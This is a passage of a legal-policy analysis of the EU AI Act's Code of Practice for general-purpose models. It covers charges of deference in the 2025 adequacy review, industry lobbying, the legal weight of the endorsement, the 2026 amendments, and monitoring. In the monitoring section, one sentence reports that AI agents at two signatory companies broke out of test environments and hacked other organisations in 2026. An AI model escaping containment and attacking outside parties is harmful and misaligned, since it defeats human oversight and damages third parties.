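The charge of deference is separate from the charge of haste, because a review can take a year and still go easy on the text. In its strongest form it consists of four arguments:

- The AI Office picked the chairs and ran the drafting, then helped to judge the result. A negative finding would have been a verdict on its own work.
- The reviewers only asked whether the Code covers the Act's duties. A text can pass that test and still leave the hardest decisions to the companies, as the Code does when it lets providers set their own risk thresholds.
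- Visible gaps, such as the lack of a measure on the training summary, did not count against the Code.
- A refusal on the eve of 2 August 2025 would have left providers without a recognised route to compliance, so refusing was hardly an option.

Few critics raised any of this with the reviewers directly. Most objected to the Code or to how the AI Office had organised the drafting, and many did so before the text was final.

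### Who objected, and to what

The creative sector objected most loudly. In March 2025, a coalition that included journalists, publishers and film and music organisations said the third draft would not make AI companies respect either the Act or EU copyright law (Fortune, 2025). IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), dated 30 July and signed by 40 organisations, called the outcome a betrayal of the Act's objectives. It covers the Code, the Commission's guidelines and the template for the training summary, and rejects "any claim that the Code of Practice strikes a fair and workable balance".

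The signatories did not mention the adequacy assessment, but they asked Parliament and the member states to "challenge the unsatisfactory process". The member states had seats on one of the two bodies reviewing the Code that week. One signatory, the publishers' association STM, later described the adequacy finding in neutral terms.

In March 2025, seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act raised an objection that bears more directly on coverage. They wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about the third draft, complaining that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. ANSA (2025), the Italian news agency, quotes them as calling it a "dangerous, undemocratic move" to narrow an agreed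 law through a code of practice. This is a serious point about any coverage test, because a code can redefine a duty and still appear to cover it. But the letter was about a draft and came four months before the review.

The members who complained in July about last-minute removals also raised concerns about due process. In the letter that IAPP quotes, they asked how the Commission could consider the Act's objectives safeguarded when it had not consulted Parliament on the changes, while "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

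Scholars wrote surprisingly little about the AI Office's double role in drafting and assessing the code. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, an academic article from early 2025, points out that the Act gives the Office a central part in drafting and sets no clear boundaries on its adequacy decisions. It predicts that the Office will use this freedom to encourage companies to comply "while navigating political pressures and industry dynamics". The article describes an incentive but does not accuse anyone of bias. Gasiola, writing in Verfassungsblog during the review, thought the Commission was "heading in the right direction".

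None of these critics argued that the deadline had tied the reviewers' hands. That argument comes from the calendar.

### Lobbying over the drafts

A lenient review would matter more if companies had changed the text in their favour before it reached the reviewers. The main evidence for this is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published with the German group LobbyControl on 30 April 2025. The investigators interviewed participants, some anonymously, and obtained confidential lobby papers by Meta, Google and Microsoft.

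The investigators found that providers had better access than anyone else. The AI Office invited a little over 30 organisations to workshops with the chairs, 15 of them American companies. The other 350 or so organisations attended large online meetings in which they could not unmute themselves or comment. They submitted questions beforehand through a website, and the Office normally took the ten with the most votes. Sources told the investigators that participants never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one participant recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

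Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but a provider had far more opportunity to argue its case.

The investigation also covers the consultants who supported the AI Office: Wavestone, Intellera and the think tank CEPS. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which has partnerships with several providers, and CEPS counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying corporate members. According to the investigators' sources, the consultants reviewed or summarised written submissions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could compromise the consultants. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet,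 2025) reports that by June the campaigners were preparing a complaint to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration. The allegation concerns the drafting, and nothing in it suggests that the consultants worked on the assessment.

Governments applied pressure as well. Euronews (2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

In the last weeks before the code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, which lends the claim some weight, but the article does not explain how they knew. The members of Parliament made a similar claim in July, hedged with "reportedly".

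The evidence for unequal access is strong, at least up to April. The documents also prove what the companies asked for, but it is harder to establish whether they got it because they asked, since the chairs had hundreds of other submissions to consider.

### What changed in the text

The clearest case is discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical wording, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the compulsory risks to the optional ones. The third draft did so. The table traces this and two copyright provisions through to the final Code. Its columns on the drafts rely on Corporate Europe Observatory.

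| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory systemic risk | Optional, and only if foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities | An example to draw on in the search for further risks, but not one of the four compulsory risks |
| Datasets from third parties | Copyright due diligence | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information | No duty to check them |
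| Outputs that infringe copyright | Prohibition on infringing uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Appropriate and proportionate safeguards, and a ban in the terms of use |

After the third draft, the drafters conceded more to companies on datasets but made the text on outputs firmer. On discrimination, the final text lies somewhere between the two drafts.

Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) compared all four versions of the Code in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. They welcomed the end of the two-tier list of risks, which members of the European Parliament had attacked in March, and noted that external evaluation had survived. They regretted the removal of whistleblower protections and found that the drafters had made significant concessions, "particularly in the last few months". Working-group experts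 told them that the Commission had become much less open around the time of the third draft. They still judged the final Code "an acceptable compromise".

They also found that the final text preserved public transparency, but the members of Parliament alleged that the Commission had let parts of it disappear. Both can be right, because the final text keeps public summaries but limits when signatories must publish them.

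Pressure in the last months also came from the other side. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told IAPP that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final draft. He added that providers had "obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code".

A coverage test compares the final text with the Act, so the history of the drafts had little bearing on it. Article 55(1) does not mention whistleblowers, for example, so the reviewers had no ground to object when protection for them disappeared from the drafts. But the history should have mattered where the Act sets a standard of quality. A reviewer who knew that a passage had been softened after companies lobbied against it had a reason to examine that passage closely, and the AI Office was in the best position to know. Digital Policy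 Alert's and CADE's summaries of the opinion do not report any such examination.

### The complaint that the Code asks too much

Companies accused the drafters of going too far. In a confidential paper on the second draft, Meta called the text "regulatory overreach", and it argued publicly that the Code's requirements "go beyond the scope of the AI Act". Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Nemitz and Oueslati mention no such condition and report that Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign.

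Significant changes followed, including fewer commitments on systemic risk, but Meta still refused to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati saw Meta's early announcement of its refusal as proof that signatures had little to do with the Code's substance, and argued that American companies also refused in order to show support for their government. Meta may instead have refused because the final text still contained the things it objected to. The Code kept the external evaluators and the copyright complaints procedure, which the Act does not expressly require.

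In *AI Act* (2025), released the day the Code came out, the technology trade association CCIA Europe complained that the final version "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". Its policy manager, Boniface de Champris, acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures, but he thought the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had become worse, and he asked for more time. Other European industries called for a pause in the Act. According to Marcelin and Apraxine, the Commission replied in July that the legal deadlines would stand but that the date for implementing the Code was open to discussion, and it suggested the end of 2025.

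Marco Leto Barone of the Information Technology Industry Council told IAPP that his group would watch how the Commission and the member states assessed the Code's alignment with the Act.

The Act offers little support for the criticism that the assessment approved a Code that demands too much. Article 56(2) asked for codes that cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so a code may go further, and checking whether it covers those duties doesn't show whether it goes too far. The industry's best argument would have been that the same paragraph requires risk measures to be proportionate. A company that finds the Code excessive can also decline to sign it, as Meta did, though the AI Office may hold non-signatories to a comparable standard.

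The same provision can burden a company and disappoint an author, as the copyright complaints procedure does, so complaints from both sides do not show that the Code struck the right balance.

### Independent chairs and a separate Board

The Commission has always stressed that 13 independent experts wrote the Code, which is a good reply to the claim that industry wrote it. The experts did not need the companies' consent, and they kept external evaluation although providers opposed it. But the experts had reasons to want signatures. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without signatures, and that the drafters therefore wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that some in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by whether large technology companies signed it.

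The drafters' independence also does not make the assessor independent. If anything, it made a separate check more necessary, because the Commission had not written the Code and needed to establish for itself that the Code matched the law.

The Commission acted as though it had already decided. On 10 July, the day the review began, Virkkunen described the Code as "Co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". She invited all providers to adhere to it and promised that doing so would secure them a route to compliance, although the assessment had yet to settle that point. Her statement would have made a negative finding embarrassing, but it is not evidence that the staff who compared the Code with Articles 53 and 55 were careless.

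The AI Office's double role was lawful, since Article 56 gave it both tasks. Critics of that role are objecting to a choice by the legislators, who presumably counted on the Board as the counterweight. In practice, the Board was a weak counterweight, since it probably worked from the AI Office's draft.

Some members of the European Parliament tried to keep the Board's role as joint assessor when the Commission proposed to reduce it. In March 2026 the Culture Committee voted by 18 to 0, with three abstentions, for an amendment that would have left the assessment with the AI Office and the Board. It argued in its *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2026) that this was necessary for "an appropriate institutional balance". The committee evidently did not mind the AI Office assessing a code the Office had helped to produce, and praised both bodies as the ones with a mandate for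 technical supervision. The final regulation did not follow the amendment.

### Voluntary signature, support in Parliament and later revision

Defenders of the finding can also point out that the Code binds only its signatories. This is a good reply to Meta's complaint but a weaker one to the charge of deference, because authors whose works companies use for training and people harmed by a model have no say in whether a provider signs. They depend on the public authority to make sure that the text companies rely on is good enough.

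The support of the Parliament's working-group co-chairs, Benifei and Michael McNamara, is more substantial because they had also signed the critical letter. MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025) quotes their statement of 16 July, which called the Code a "compromise that retains core protections". According to CADE, they acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had shaped the drafting, but thought the Code still balanced industry's concerns with civil society's demands. They urged all providers to sign it and the Commission to resist attempts to dilute it. Agence Europe's *MEPs Benifei and McNamara welcome "first level of protection"* also reports their fears about how companies would implement the Code.

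But the co-chairs had weighed the Code politically, two weeks before the assessment was finished. One can reasonably prefer a weakened code to none and still expect the reviewers to list its weaknesses. Critics of the process outside Parliament also often supported the result. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) records accusations that American companies had privileged access, alongside praise for an inclusive process, and concludes that the Code could still play a vital role in global AI governance.

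The remaining reply is that the Code can be revised. Torchio and Goodgeri expected a review by 2027 at the latest and had already listed changes for it, including interim Model Reports before release and copyright measures that go beyond web crawling.

Nothing in Article 56(6) stopped the reviewers from finding the Code adequate and publishing such a list themselves, naming the points that the first revision had to address. The deadline may explain why they did not refuse, but it does not explain why they expressed no reservations, since doing so would not have prevented any company from using the Code to comply on 2 August. The closest thing to a qualification in the summaries of the opinion is the remark that the reporting commitments are adequate for current implementation. The Commission's account of the Board's assessment mentions no conditions.

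### The objection about energy use

On 29 July 2025, three days before the adequacy finding, the German member of the European Parliament Sergey Lagodinsky attacked the "N/A" option for training energy on the Model Documentation Form. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* that he argued the exemption violated the Act and urged the Commission to fix it in the adequacy assessment.

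The objection was a narrow legal one and fell within the test, but the Commission found that the Code addresses Annex XI, apparently without discussing the exemption. Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman, as Bertuzzi's *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* reported on 30 October 2025.

The Commission told the complainant that its role was limited to deciding whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and did not extend to amending the Code to match the Act, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

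The Commission was right that Article 56(6) gave it no power to rewrite the Code, but that did not prevent it from judging individual provisions. The paragraph requires an assessment of whether codes cover "the obligations" in two articles, which means looking at each obligation. The Commission had already gone through the Act's obligations one by one in its opinion. It had also accepted xAI's signature for a single chapter, which would make little sense if the Code could only be accepted or rejected as a whole.

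If the Commission's view were correct, the third argument for deference would be almost impossible to answer. A reviewer who can only accept or reject 40 measures together will never reject them all over one bad entry on a form, so every minor departure from the Act would remain. An honest reviewer could still say that the entry falls short and that signatories should not rely on it.

The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She asked the Commission to address the energy requirements specifically and to clarify its claim that it could not assess individual elements. She also asked how it would decide whether to approve the Code by implementing act, which the complainant had suggested as a way to apply it uniformly across the EU. She wanted a first meeting by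 20 March. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* still listed the inquiry as ongoing that spring.

That part of her inquiry has had little practical purpose since July 2026, when approval by implementing act was removed. Her question about individual provisions still matters for assessing any revised Code.

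## What does the endorsement mean in law?

The endorsement gives companies that sign the Code a recognised way to show the AI Office that they meet Articles 53 and 55. It does not make the Code binding or protect a signatory from an investigation or a fine. Several law firms told their clients that signatories would get more than this. The legislators removed one source of the confusion in July 2026 but left a few imprecise words in the Act.

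### What a provider gains from reliance

Under Article 53(4), providers of general-purpose AI models "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance with Article 53. Article 55(2) gives providers of models with systemic risk the same option for their extra duties. A provider that does not rely on a code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

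Signatories mainly differ from other providers in how much they have to argue for themselves. The Commission and the Board have already accepted that the Code covers the Act's duties, so a signatory mostly has to show that it keeps its commitments. Any other provider must first persuade the AI Office that its own method would satisfy the Act, and then show that it follows it. On cybersecurity, for example, a signatory can go through the protections in the Code's Appendix 4 and supply evidence for each. A company with a different security design has to argue that it meets the Act's requirement of "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

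On its web page in August 2025, the European Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and "more legal certainty". By September 2026 it had changed this to "more legal certainty and trust".

The AI Office was also lenient in its first year. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* reports that if signatories did not implement the whole Code at once, the Office would assume they were acting in good faith and would not necessarily treat them as having broken their commitments. The Commission said it would enforce the rules fully from 2 August 2026.

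The code on AI-generated content gives some indication of how the Commission may treat signatories after that. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) reports that enforcement against that code's signatories will focus on whether they adhere to it, and that non-signatories may face more requests for information. National authorities also help enforce the transparency duties, so the AI Office may not take exactly the same approach to general-purpose models.

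Article 53(4) lets providers rely on codes "within the meaning of Article 56" to show compliance, and does not require that a code has been assessed favourably. On a strict reading, a provider could have relied on the Code without any endorsement. But the Commission decides whether a provider's evidence is good enough, and an unendorsed Code would have been weak evidence.

Providers may also rely on the Code only "until a harmonised standard is published", and it is unclear from the provision what happens if a standard covers only some of the duties. On a literal reading, a standard on technical documentation would also end reliance on the Copyright chapter. The next sentence of Article 53(4) suggests a more sensible reading, because it gives standards effect only "to the extent that" they cover the obligations. Reliance on the Code should therefore end for each duty only when a standard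 covers that duty.

### Why a signatory can still infringe the Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, or failed to supply information, carry out a measure the Commission requested, or give access to a model for evaluation.

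Breaking the Code is not on this list. A signatory that skips a measure but meets the underlying duty in another way has not infringed the Act. A signatory can also follow the Code and still infringe the Act, for example by setting a lenient risk threshold, documenting it fully and leaving a serious risk unmitigated. The Commission endorsed the Code's text before any signatory had applied it to a model under the new duties.

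Signing can still help a company contest a fine. A fine requires intention or negligence, so a company that carefully followed a measure the Commission had accepted can argue that it was not negligent. This argument would be much weaker if the company knew the measure did not work for its own model.

Signing can also affect the size of a fine. When the Commission sets the amount, it must take into account commitments made in codes of practice, along with the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Latham & Watkins concluded that adherence may help reduce sanctions. That is the natural reading for a company that kept its commitments, but Article 101 does not specify whether commitments should lower or raise a fine. If a company promised to report certain incidents within five days and knowingly took 30, the Commission could treat the promise as proof that the company knew what was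 expected.

The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. It does not have to give the Code the same weight the Commission did.

### No presumption of conformity

Article 53(4) gives a presumption of conformity only to providers that comply with harmonised standards. King & Spalding's *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025), a client alert published ten days before the Commission's opinion, wrongly stated that signatories of the Code "enjoy a rebuttable presumption of conformity".

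Suppose a harmonised standard required companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. If a company met that deadline, the AI Office would have to show why the report was still late under the Act. Measure 9.3 of the Code sets the same deadline, but a signatory that meets it has only offered evidence that it complied with the Act. The AI Office can accept that evidence, or it can ask for more without first showing that anything is wrong.

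Signing the code makes less difference once the Commission wants to impose a fine, because the Commission must then establish an infringement whether or not the company signed. Signing matters most earlier, when the AI Office is deciding how many questions to ask.

Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) correctly told clients that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance and that the Code "does not provide legal certainty". This is compatible with the Commission's promise of "more legal certainty", which compares signatories with companies that use other methods to show compliance. A signatory knows better than a non-signatory what the AI Office will look for, but it cannot be certain of the result.

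### Approval with general validity

Until July 2026, the Commission could also have approved the Code through an implementing act and given it "general validity", but it did not. The table compares the endorsement with the two instruments that commentators confused it with.

| | Endorsement of 1 August 2025 | Approval by implementing act | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission and the Board, separately | The Commission, under the control of a committee of member states | A standardisation organisation drafts it and the Commission publishes the reference |
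| Binding act | No | Yes | Companies may choose whether to follow it |
| Effect | Supports reliance on the Code | "General validity" across the EU | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers |
| Position for general-purpose models | In place | Never used, and no longer possible since 27 July 2026 | None existed when the duties began to apply |

The Act did not define general validity. It probably meant that authorities in every member state would have to recognise the Code as a suitable way to comply. It would not have forced companies to follow the Code, since Article 53(4) let them use other means. The Commission had a separate power, in Article 56(9), to make rules that bind everyone.

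Uniform recognition would also have added little for general-purpose models, because the Commission itself enforces their providers' duties. Such recognition would matter more for a code that 27 sets of national authorities apply.

Several commentators nevertheless described the August finding as an approval. Latham & Watkins wrote in September 2025 that "through its endorsement" the Code "has general validity". That claim was wrong, although the same article correctly described the Code as non-binding and warned that following it does not rule out fines. Baker McKenzie (2025) wrote that the Commission had confirmed the Code's "formal approval". In July, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) had forecast approval by implementing act, which was reasonable at the time.

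It is easy to mistake the Commission's assessment of the Code for an approval that gives it general validity, because the old Article 56(6) put assessment and approval in the same paragraph and the Commission's own publicity used the broad word "endorsement". A company that made this mistake might think that it had to follow the Code even if it had not signed it. It might also think that the member states had voted on a binding act, when their representatives had only given the Board's advisory view.

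CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made a smaller mistake when it reported that the Code "meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55". Those articles place requirements on providers, so a code can cover the requirements but only a provider can meet them.

### What the Commission's opinion is worth

Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, opinions have no binding force, so neither companies nor courts have to follow the Commission's opinion. Article 263 of the same treaty excludes opinions from the acts that the Court of Justice can annul. The rightsholders who called the Code a betrayal of the AI Act therefore had no straightforward way to challenge the finding itself in court.

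The opinion still matters a good deal to signatories because the Commission both wrote it and enforces the duties. If the AI Office accused a signatory of neglecting a duty that the Code had left out, the company would answer that the Commission had found no such gap, and the Commission would at least have to explain what had changed.

A company might also argue that it had a legitimate expectation, which EU courts protect when an authority has given someone precise and unconditional assurances. The opinion probably does not give such assurances. It concerns the Code in general, and the Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Digital Policy Alert also reports that the Commission described the Code as open to monitoring, evaluation and adaptation. The opinion is therefore a strong defence against the claim that the Code omits a duty, but a weak one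 against the claim that the company did too little.

National courts can still become involved, mostly through other laws. A court hearing a copyright case would apply copyright law, on which the Commission took no position. Latham & Watkins notes that the AI Act creates no right to damages, and expects people who suffer harm to bring claims under the EU's data protection regulation or other laws. It thinks documentation prepared under the Code could help a company defend itself. But the documents would help only as evidence of the company's conduct, and a judge could give the same weight to equally good records from a non-signatory.

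### What the Board's assessment is worth

The European Commission describes the Board as a "key advisory body". The Board's assessment does not bind any court or national authority, including the authorities of states that voted for it. A data protection authority that found a model's training unlawful could act against the provider without contradicting the Board, because the Board considered only whether the Code covers two articles of the AI Act.

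The Board's assessment mattered in 2025 because Article 56(6) required it. It also had some political value, because a government whose representative had supported the finding would look awkward attacking the Code later. But the Board cannot fine a provider of a general-purpose model or decide whether the provider's alternative means of compliance are adequate. The Commission's opinion is therefore more useful to a signatory worried about enforcement.

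### If only one body had found the Code adequate

If the Commission had found the Code adequate and the Board had not, companies could probably still have relied on it. Article 53(4) does not mention the Board, and the Commission would have accepted the evidence. But the legal position would have been weaker. Article 56(6) made assessment a joint task, so an opponent of the Code could have argued that it had not passed the assessment the Act required. A court reviewing a fine would also have seen that the two bodies disagreed about whether the Code covered the duty in question.

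If the Board had found the Code adequate and the Commission had not, signatories could formally still have relied on it, but doing so would have been almost useless. They would have had to convince the Commission of their compliance using a text it had publicly found inadequate. The Commission could also have replaced the Code with binding common rules under Article 56(9).

A split today would be simpler in law, because since July 2026 only the Commission decides on adequacy and the Board advises it.

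### What the 2026 regulation removed, and why

Recital 41 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the legislators' reasons for deleting the approval power. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret a law's articles.

In recital 41, the legislators argued that the Commission should impose harmonised conditions by implementing act only where strictly necessary. Approval of codes of practice was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. This confirms that approval was never a condition for reliance and makes King & Spalding's reading of the Act untenable.

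The Commission can no longer turn an adequate code into a binding act. Under the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council, it can still set binding common rules for AI-generated content if it finds a code on that subject inadequate. It keeps the equivalent power for general-purpose models under Article 56(9).

An opinion is quicker to adopt and easier to revise than a binding act, but critics of the Code have fewer ways to contest it. A binding act would have required a vote by representatives of the member states, and people with a sufficient legal interest could have asked the Court of Justice to annul it.

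### The word "approved" in Article 53(4)

The legislators deleted the approval power in Article 56 but did not adjust Article 53. In the text of the Act that the European Commission displayed on 27 July 2026, Article 53(4) still requires providers "who do not adhere to an approved code of practice" to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance.

Read literally, this would prevent providers from relying on the Code, even though the same paragraph allows them to rely on codes of practice. Nobody has approved the Code by implementing act, and nobody can now approve a code that way, so every signatory would have to show alternative means of complying with every duty.

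The sentence was badly drafted even before the amendment. It applies to providers that do not adhere to an approved code "or" do not comply with a harmonised standard. Read literally, it would require a company that followed an approved code to show alternative means of compliance as long as no standard existed. Since the literal reading produces an absurd result here too, it is a poor guide to the meaning of "approved".

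The better reading is that "approved" now means "assessed as adequate". Recital 41 supports this directly, as does a recital of the original Act that describes alternative means as an option for providers that "choose not to rely" on a code or a standard. The Commission already treated the word this way before the amendment, when it told xAI to use alternative means only for the two chapters xAI had not signed. If the Commission had required a formally approved code, it would have had to ask every signatory to use alternative means for the whole Code.

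The leftover word was most likely an oversight. The legislators had the opportunity to change it and did not, but they explained in recital 41 that providers should be able to rely on codes without approval. Correcting the word would take one line in the next amendment.

### The reference to Article 54(2)

Recital 41 also contains an error. According to the recital, providers should be able to rely on codes under "Article 53(4) and Article 54(2)". But Article 54 covers the authorised representatives that non-EU providers must appoint, and its second paragraph has nothing to do with codes. The legislators almost certainly meant Article 55(2), which lets providers rely on codes for their systemic-risk duties.

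The right to rely on the Safety and Security chapter comes from Article 55(2) itself, and a recital cannot take it away. Companies therefore have little reason to worry that the recital confirms reliance for documentation and copyright but not for systemic risk. However, anyone who wants to use recital 41 to interpret Article 55(2) must first explain that the number it cites is wrong.

### Whether the 2025 assessment still counts

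Recital 41 refers to codes assessed as adequate "pursuant to Article 56(6)", which now requires the Commission to take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. In 2025 the Commission wrote its opinion before the Board did, so if the new requirement applied to past assessments, the Code's would not meet it.

The amendment probably does not apply to the 2025 assessment. An amendment normally governs what authorities do after it takes effect, and the assessment was finished almost a year before this one did. The test is also the same in both versions of the paragraph. The new rule exists to make the Commission listen to the Board, and the Board raised no public objection in 2025.

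The dates also support continuity. The regulation entered into force six days before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the legislators gave legal certainty as the reason for this speed in recital 46. They probably did not mean to remove the basis for signatories' reliance that same week without mentioning it.

The Commission evidently regards the finding as valid, since it still presented the endorsement as current on its page in September 2026. A court could disagree, but that would probably do little damage. The first sentence of Article 53(4) would still let providers rely on codes of practice in general, and the Commission could ask the Board for an opinion and repeat the assessment. The 2025 finding covers the Code's text of July 2025, so if the Code were substantially revised, signatories would need a new assessment before they could claim the same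 support for new measures.

### A full signatory, xAI and a non-signatory

By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, down from 26 in August 2025. Three companies had joined the list and eight had left it, none of the eight a large AI developer. The Commission's page gives no reason for the removals. Some of the eight may not have been providers of general-purpose models, in which case they had no duties to demonstrate compliance with.

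The table compares three providers, on the assumption that each has a model with systemic risk.

| | Full signatory, such as OpenAI | xAI | Non-signatory, such as Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | Articles 53 and 55 | The same | The same |
| Documentation and copyright policy | Can rely on the Code | Alternative adequate means | Alternative adequate means |
| Public summary of training content | The AI Office's template | The same template | The same template |
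| Systemic risk | Can rely on the Code | Can rely on the Code | Alternative adequate means |
| Presumption of conformity | None | None | None |
| Code commitments that count when the Commission sets a fine | All 12 | The ten on safety and security | None |

xAI's position is unusual because the Act provides for partial adherence only in the other direction. Under Article 56(7), providers whose models do not present systemic risk may limit their adherence to the duties in Article 53. The Act has no matching rule for a company that accepts the chapter on systemic risk and leaves out the other two.

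The Commission accepted xAI's signature even though it covered only one chapter of the Code. This is defensible because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) separately allow providers to rely on the Code, each for its own set of duties. Accepting the signature also gives the AI Office firm commitments on the most demanding chapter, which it would not have had if it had insisted that xAI sign the whole Code.

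Suppose attackers use a model from each of the three companies in a serious cybersecurity breach, and each company reports it to the AI Office 12 days after learning of its model's involvement. OpenAI and xAI would have missed the five-day limit in Measure 9.3. The Commission would still have to find that 12 days was an "undue delay" under Article 55(1)(c), but the delay would be hard to defend because both companies had accepted a much shorter limit.

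Meta never accepted that limit and could argue that a careful investigation took 12 days. The AI Office would probably compare Meta's conduct with the Code anyway, because the Code indicates what other providers consider feasible. But the Office would have to justify the comparison, and Meta could answer that a voluntary text cannot set deadlines for companies that did not sign it.

Suppose a software company building on each model asks for information it needs to meet its own duties under the Act, and waits 40 days for a reply. OpenAI would have broken its promise in the Transparency chapter to answer within 14 days, unless the circumstances were exceptional. xAI and Meta made no such promise. Article 53(1)(b) requires them to make the information available but sets no deadline, so the AI Office would have to judge whether their own procedures were adequate.

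A company could also follow the Code closely without signing it, by filling in the Model Documentation Form, adopting the incident deadlines and presenting all this as its alternative adequate means of compliance. The AI Office would find it difficult to reject methods that the Commission has already found to cover the duties. The company would have no commitments for the Commission to consider when setting a fine, but it could depart from any measure without breaking a public promise.

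## How is the Code checked after the endorsement?

Besides assessing adequacy, the Commission and the Board must regularly monitor whether participants achieve a code's objectives and how the code contributes to the proper application of the Act (Article 56(6)). By early December 2026, neither had published any results of this monitoring for the Code. The Code's hardest test so far came from outside this procedure in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations.

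### What the monitoring duty requires

The monitoring duty dates from the original Act, and the July 2026 amendment kept it while making the Commission the sole judge of adequacy. The paragraph requires monitoring "regularly" but sets no interval or method. It requires the Commission to publish its assessment of adequacy but not the monitoring results. The Commission and the Board may therefore have been monitoring the Code since August 2025 without the public seeing any of it.

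The Code's overarching objective is also too vague to show whether the Code is succeeding in a given year. In Zacherl's unofficial online copy, that objective is to improve the functioning of the internal market and promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while protecting interests such as health and safety. The commitments are more specific, but checking them shows only whether signatories keep their promises, not whether the promises are the right ones.

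### Why the Code has no performance indicators

Under Article 56(4), codes were to include key performance indicators "as appropriate". The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still contained examples, and the chairs wrote that they were continuing to deliberate on specific ones, but the final text has none.

The Commission acknowledged this in its opinion and considered indicators not currently appropriate. According to CADE, it found the reporting commitments sufficient for now, especially those on systemic risk. Werner reports that it also encouraged exploring performance metrics and expanding reporting in future versions of the Code.

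There were good reasons to wait before setting indicators. On 1 August 2025 no provider had yet worked under the new duties, so there was no baseline. Tests of AI models also become outdated quickly, and a company that must reach a particular score will tend to train for it. Article 56(5), in Springlex's copy of the Act, also requires indicators to reflect differences in size and capacity between participants, which is difficult when the signatories range from Google to small European firms.

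These are much stronger reasons not to set targets, such as a percentage of dangerous requests that a model must refuse, than not to collect figures at all. For example, the AI Office could record how often signatories use an exception without setting an acceptable number.

Without indicators, nobody has agreed what would count as failure. If every signatory set a lenient threshold for biological risk, each Model Report would still be complete and each release would still follow the procedure, so the reporting would seem fine. The AI Office would have to notice the pattern itself and then argue that it was a problem. Otherwise, the signs of failure would be accidents, enforcement cases and complaints, which mostly come after the harm.

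### Three indicators the AI Office could use

The AI Office could calculate the indicators in the table below mostly from the incident reports and Model Reports that signatories already have to send it.

| Indicator | What it would reveal | What it would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Days from a serious incident to the company becoming aware of it, and from then to its first report | Whether companies meet the Code's deadlines, and how long incidents go unnoticed | Incidents that nobody detected |
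| Number of Model Reports on models that independent outside evaluators tested, with the reason for each exception | Whether the exceptions for "similarly safe or safer" models and for failed searches are becoming the rule | Whether the tests were any good, or the company's risk threshold was too high |
| Number of Model Reports that analyse a systemic risk beyond the four specified ones | Whether fundamental-rights risks disappear when companies decide which risks to analyse | Whether a company was right to drop a particular risk |

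The first indicator needs two separate figures because the Code's deadlines start only when a company notices an incident, so a company could detect an incident late and still report it on time. The total number of incidents would be a poor indicator because a low total could mean either safe models or careless monitoring.

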